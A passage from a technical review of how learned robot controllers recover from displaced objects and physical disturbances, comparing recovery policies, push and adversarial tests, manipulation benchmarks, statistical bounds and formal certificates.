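None of these controllers is designed to bring back an object that has ended up far from where it was in the demonstrations. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a second policy for this situation.

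A program estimates how often the object was in each region of space during the demonstrations. If the object is somewhere it rarely appeared, a recovery policy moves it towards more common positions, and the original policy takes over once the object is there. The recovery policy learns from the same demonstrations, expressed relative to the object, so a grasp recorded on the right of the table can also be used on the left.

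| Task | Original policy, familiar start | Original policy, unfamiliar start | With recovery policy, unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Putting a square part on a peg (simulated) | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| Placing a bottle (real robot) | 60% | 0% | 70% |

The average success rate from unfamiliar starts rose from about 3% to 81%. The method needs no new recovery demonstrations, but it works only if the old motions remain correct in the new place. A wall beside the object could block them. The method also needs the object's exact position and orientation, and assumes that the object is rigid. The tests began with the object out of place and did not include a push during the task.

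The second policy can also produce recovery data for the original policy. Gao and colleagues ran the second policy from 100 unfamiliar starts in each simulated task and added the recordings to the original policy's training data. The original policy then succeeded by itself from 80% of unfamiliar starts with the T-shaped block and 76% with the square part, and did no worse than before from familiar ones.

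## Testing under disturbance and the limits of recovery

A policy that copes with an object in an unfamiliar place may still fail when someone moves the object during the task. Engineers test for this by disturbing the robot, and the result depends on the force, timing and direction of the disturbance.

The scalar system shows all three effects when its motor is limited to |u| ≤ 0.1 and the expert applies u = −0.7x up to that limit. After a push to 0.3, full correction reduces the deviation to 0.26, 0.212 and 0.154 over three steps. A second push of 0.3 in the same direction then takes the system to 0.454, from which it still recovers. One step earlier, the same push would have taken it to 0.512, where full correction cannot stop the deviation from growing. A push in the opposite direction would have brought the system closer to its path.

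Results on humanoids also depend on the force and direction of the disturbance. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), four policies did equally well under pushes of 30 newtons and differed only at higher forces. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), one controller passed 8 of 10 trials when an operator pulled the robot's torso with 40 to 60 newtons, but none of 10 when the same force pulled it sideways. The test in *HAFO* (2025) raises the force in each of eight directions until the robot loses its balance, which gives a limit for each direction instead of a success rate at one arbitrary force.

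A success rate also doesn't show how long recovery takes. The scalar expert needs 4 steps of full correction from 0.3 and 20 steps from 0.49 before its ordinary feedback is enough. Both runs count as successes, but the second leaves much more time for another gust to make it fail. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports both measures for general-purpose AI agents that control robots directly. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the agents recovered from 37.7% of failed actions within ten further actions and from 63.7% by the end of the episode.

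Relative measures of robustness can mislead, because a controller can score well by being equally inaccurate under weak and strong disturbances. *ThorArena* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids under external forces, divides the tracking error under low forces by the error under high forces, so a ratio near 1 means that stronger forces add little error. A controller called TWIST2 had the best ratio, but another, Thor2, had the smallest error at both force levels.

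### Random pushes and worst-case pushes

Random tests can miss a weakness. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, four standard push tests, including random impacts and maximum pushes in random directions, never toppled a simulated four-legged robot in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limits toppled it every time. Zero falls in 1,000 random trials put the fall rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for pushes drawn at random in the same way.

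The scalar system has the same gap between random and worst-case tests. When it starts at a deviation of 0.45 and gusts of up to 0.02 act at each step, the expert loses control of the system in roughly one run in a thousand if the gusts are independent and uniformly distributed. If the gusts always push outwards at full strength, the deviation rises to 0.46 after one step and the system never recovers.

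People are not much better than random tests at finding sequences that topple the robot. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot by joystick, and three succeeded. They also attacked a stronger controller, which had been used in a competition held in underground tunnels. False commands, errors in the sensed tilt and small forces on the feet did not topple the robot individually, but any two together did, so testing one disturbance at a time would have missed this weakness. False commands toppled the real robot when combined with tilt errors of up to 3 degrees, but not with errors of up to 2 degrees.

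The smallest force range that lets an adversary topple a robot can serve as a measure of robustness. This measure can overestimate robustness, since a better adversary might topple the robot with a smaller range.

### Four tasks with fifteen trials each

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tested their method, SiLRI, under disturbance on real robot arms. SiLRI combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. It copies the operator closely in states where the operator acts consistently and relies more on reward where the operator's actions vary. In the disturbed trials, a person moved the object while the robot was approaching or pushing it.

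The table gives successes out of 15, first without and then with the disturbance. HIL-SERL and ConRFT are earlier reinforcement-learning methods that also use takeovers.

| Method | Close a bin | Push a T-shaped block | Hang a knot | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 14 → 1 | 8 → 4 | 8 → 4 | 13 → 4 |
| HIL-SERL | 14 → 5 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 4 |
| ConRFT | 15 → 7 | 7 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 13 → 9 |
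| SiLRI | 15 → 14 | 10 → 7 | 15 → 8 | 13 → 12 |

The first column is the clearest evidence that success without disturbances predicts little about success with them. All four methods closed the bin 14 or 15 times when nobody touched it, but their successes under disturbance ranged from 1 to 14.

Disturbances reduced SiLRI's success rate from 87% to 80% at picking up the spoon, and from 100% to 53% on the ornamental knot. Zhao and colleagues report that in most of the knot failures, the arm moved above the displaced knot but did not close its gripper. Reinforcement learning had trained the arm's motion, but plain behaviour cloning had trained the gripper commands, which may explain these failures.

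Rates from 15 trials are very uncertain. A standard 95% range is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96. For 12 successes out of 15 it runs from 55% to 93%, for 8 out of 15 from 30% to 75%, and for 15 out of 15 from 80% to 100%. The drop on the knot is still convincing. If the disturbance made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. But SiLRI's lead over ConRFT on the disturbed spoon, 12 against 9, would occur about 43% of the time between two equally good policies.

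Even these ranges are probably too narrow. On three of the tasks, the 15 disturbed trials were five displacements repeated three times each, and repeats of the same displacement are likely to have similar outcomes.

Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026). Finer scores can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison that needs 80 trials when each is scored only as a success or failure, but 18 when the score is continuous. Recording how far the robot got, or how long it took to recover, therefore makes a small test more informative.

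### Benchmarks for large robot models

In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disturbed vision-language-action models during ten long simulated tasks. They knocked the arm off course, forced the gripper open while it carried an object, moved the target object 12 centimetres or tipped it over. Each disturbance came early, midway or late in the relevant part of the task. Without help, the models averaged between 12.8% and 43.5%.

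| Model | Arm knocked | Gripper opened | Object moved | Object tipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 37.0% | 65.0% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| X-VLA | 60.5% | 51.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.7% | 65.0% | 13.5% | 10.3% |

X-VLA handled knocks to the arm best but was among the weakest when the object moved, so an average over disturbances can hide poor performance on the one that matters for a given job. The timing of these physical disturbances made little difference. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 undisturbed trials, depending on the task, but in 9 of 20 after a knock to the arm and 4 of 20 after an operator rearranged the objects.

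A policy that approaches objects better can have a higher overall success rate even if it recovers no better from failures. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore score recovery only after confirming that the robot has reached a failed state. In simulation, they held the gripper open for about a second as each grasp began. The success rate of π0.5 over ten two-armed tasks fell from 27.4% to 15.0%, while their own model, trained partly on recoveries, reached 37.0% after the failed grasp. When they increased the recovery demonstrations from 50 to 200 per task on two real tasks, success with a person disturbing the robot rose from 30% to 75%, though with only ten trials per task.

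*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 failure states that six kinds of model had reached on their own in simulated tasks, rather than staging failures. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time on the standard version of these tasks. When it started from the failure states, its average success rate across the four task groups was 23.0% (the paper's text gives 20.8%). Models did best when they only had to repeat a failed grasp. In the largest task group, no model succeeded when it first had to clear away an obstruction created by the failure.

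Every test starts from a state where some model has already gone wrong, so these low rates do not predict how often a robot would fail in ordinary use. The standard ranking is also a poor guide to recovery. One model led another by 14.4 percentage points on the ordinary tasks in that group but trailed it by 5 points when both started from the failure states.

Liu and colleagues also added recovery demonstrations to the training data. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery average to 25.4%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly to 96.6%. They conclude that the new skill hardly transfers to mistakes the policy makes during normal runs. The results for a second model, GR00T N1.5, are better evidence for this because OpenVLA-OFT had less than three points left to gain. GR00T N1.5 had more room to improve, but its success rate rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

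These three benchmarks leave the robot's mechanics unchanged. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) covers joints that lock, lose part of their range or develop more friction, so the same command produces a different motion.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Reachability analysis accounts for every disturbance within a given bound, rather than testing a sample. It takes a model, a set of starting states and the disturbance bound, and computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach. If that set contains no failure states, the machine cannot fail as long as those assumptions hold.

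Suppose a network's action in the scalar system is within 0.005 of the expert's for every deviation up to 0.1, and gusts never exceed 0.01. Then the next deviation is at most 0.05 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.065. A system that starts within 0.1 of its path therefore stays within 0.1, regardless of the order of the gusts.

The 0.005 bound is difficult to prove for every state in the interval, because testing many states still leaves gaps between them. A simple method computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer and then treats the state and the action as unrelated. With a state of up to 0.1 and an action of up to 0.075, it calculates that the next deviation could reach 0.12 + 0.075 + 0.01 = 0.205, and so fails to certify a policy that is in fact safe. More precise methods track how the action depends on the state, but they require more computation.

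Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, calculate how an uncertain start affects spacecraft and drones that cloned networks control. In one case, a spacecraft descends to 1 kilometre above an asteroid. The moment it gets there depends on how it started, so they cannot simply examine its state at a fixed time. Instead they proceed as follows:

1. Write the later state as a polynomial in the starting deviation and the time.
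2. Solve for the time at which the spacecraft reaches 1 kilometre, as a polynomial in the starting deviation.
3. Substitute this time into the first polynomial, which then gives the arrival state from the starting deviation alone.
4. Use the result to convert the average and spread of the starting deviations into those of the arrival states.

The example requirement was that the spacecraft arrive at no more than 15 metres per second in 95% of cases, with its mass uncertain by 5%. The calculation gave 98%.

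This calculation covers only uncertainty in the starting state, with no gusts, engine faults or model errors during the flight. It is also an approximation, not a strict proof. The polynomials stop at the seventh or eighth order, and Origer and colleagues estimate their valid range for one state variable at a time. The 98% figure also depends on the assumption that arrival velocities follow a normal distribution. In simulations with 10,000 random deviations of each variable, the networks tolerated deviations beyond the estimated range, which suggests that the estimate is conservative.

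A statistical certificate needs no access to the network at all. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, run a policy N times with random noise on its sensors and actions. They count a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit, so a policy cannot look safe by giving up early. If no run fails, the true failure rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

1 − δ^(1/N)

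If 59 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). This bound applies only to the kind of noise used in the test. The four-legged robot survived 1,000 random pushes, which would give a much lower bound on its failure rate under such pushes, but an adversary could topple it every time.

### States that no controller can bring back

In the scalar system with |u| at most 0.1, the strongest possible correction takes a positive deviation x to 1.2x − 0.1. This is smaller than x only if

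0.2x < 0.1, so x < 0.5

At a deviation of exactly 0.5, full correction holds the deviation constant, and above 0.5 it grows whatever the controller does. No training data can change this limit. A steady outward wind force of 0.02 uses a fifth of the motor's strength and lowers the limit to 0.4, so a system that recovers from 0.45 in still air would not recover from 0.45 in that wind.

A robot that fails to recover is not necessarily past such a limit. The same system can fail for four reasons.

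| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The policy does nothing at 0.3, where full correction would work | Recovery examples near 0.3 |
| Hidden cause | The motor may be wired backwards, and at 0.34 a full command in the wrong direction leads to 0.508 | Small test commands and a memory of their effects |
| Limited expert | The operator never uses more than half the motor's strength and cannot recover from 0.25 or beyond | A better expert, a planner or reinforcement learning |
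| Physical limit | At 0.5, full correction only holds the deviation constant | A stronger motor or an earlier response |

Operators were limited experts on the knot task, acting inconsistently and often slowly near the small hook. HG-DAgger only copies the operators, and its success rate fell to 40% during training as their corrections accumulated. SiLRI reached 100% because it could also learn from reward.

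To distinguish a physical limit from the other causes, an engineer can have a planner or another operator try to recover from the same state. If any attempt succeeds, the state is recoverable, but repeated failures don't prove that it is unrecoverable unless the search covers every possible action. Geometry sometimes rules out certain actions. In the simulated tasks of *Imagining Recovery*, a tipped book is too wide for the gripper to grasp, though the robot might still be able to slide it to the edge of the table first.

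### Continuing, retreating or stopping

After a disturbance, a robot can continue from where it is, return to a familiar state, or stop. A robot that continues, as I-BFM's humanoid does, needs training examples that start from many displaced states and reach the goal. If it first returns to a familiar state, as in RaC, it needs examples of that return, but can rely on ordinary demonstrations for the rest of the task.

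CoRe, a method from Zhang and colleagues, returns the robot to familiar states without using any recovery data. It learns what a policy's internal activity looks like in successful runs and interrupts the policy when that activity becomes unusual. It then uses synthetic camera images to predict how the policy would have continued from the last normal state. A conventional planner moves the arm and any relevant displaced objects to a point on this predicted path, and the policy takes over again.

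On the real arm, this raised success from 4 out of 20 to 19 out of 20 after the objects were rearranged. In the simulated disturbance tests, π0.5's success rate rose from 43.5% to 88.2%, but the simulator put displaced objects back directly. Allowing for grasps that would have failed lowers the 88.2% to 81.9%.

They also compared three places for the robot to return to, in simulated runs where the instruction changed midway. Returning to the start gave 88.5% success, returning to the last normal state 89.6%, and joining the imagined path 90.7%. These rates hardly differ, but joining the imagined path saved about a third of the remaining steps. Planning took about ten seconds, which is acceptable for a tabletop robot arm but too slow for a humanoid that is falling.

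Stopping requires a state in which the machine can safely remain. The scalar system has no such state away from its path, because it drifts further when the motor is off. A walking robot has a similar problem, so *SafeFall* (2025) trains a network to predict falls and a policy to fall with less damage, for example by bracing with the elbows. With a walking controller not used in its training, the policy roughly halved the peak forces on the joints and at the points of contact. The fall predictor needed retraining, however, because the new controller moved differently before a fall. Training data for stopping must therefore include failures, preferably from the controller in use.

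The choice between trying to recover and stopping also depends on how well the engineer knows the success rate. If a failed attempt is four times as bad as stopping, and a successful one does no harm, trying is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 75% of the time. A measured 12 successes out of 15 is above that threshold, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%, so the result doesn't settle the choice.
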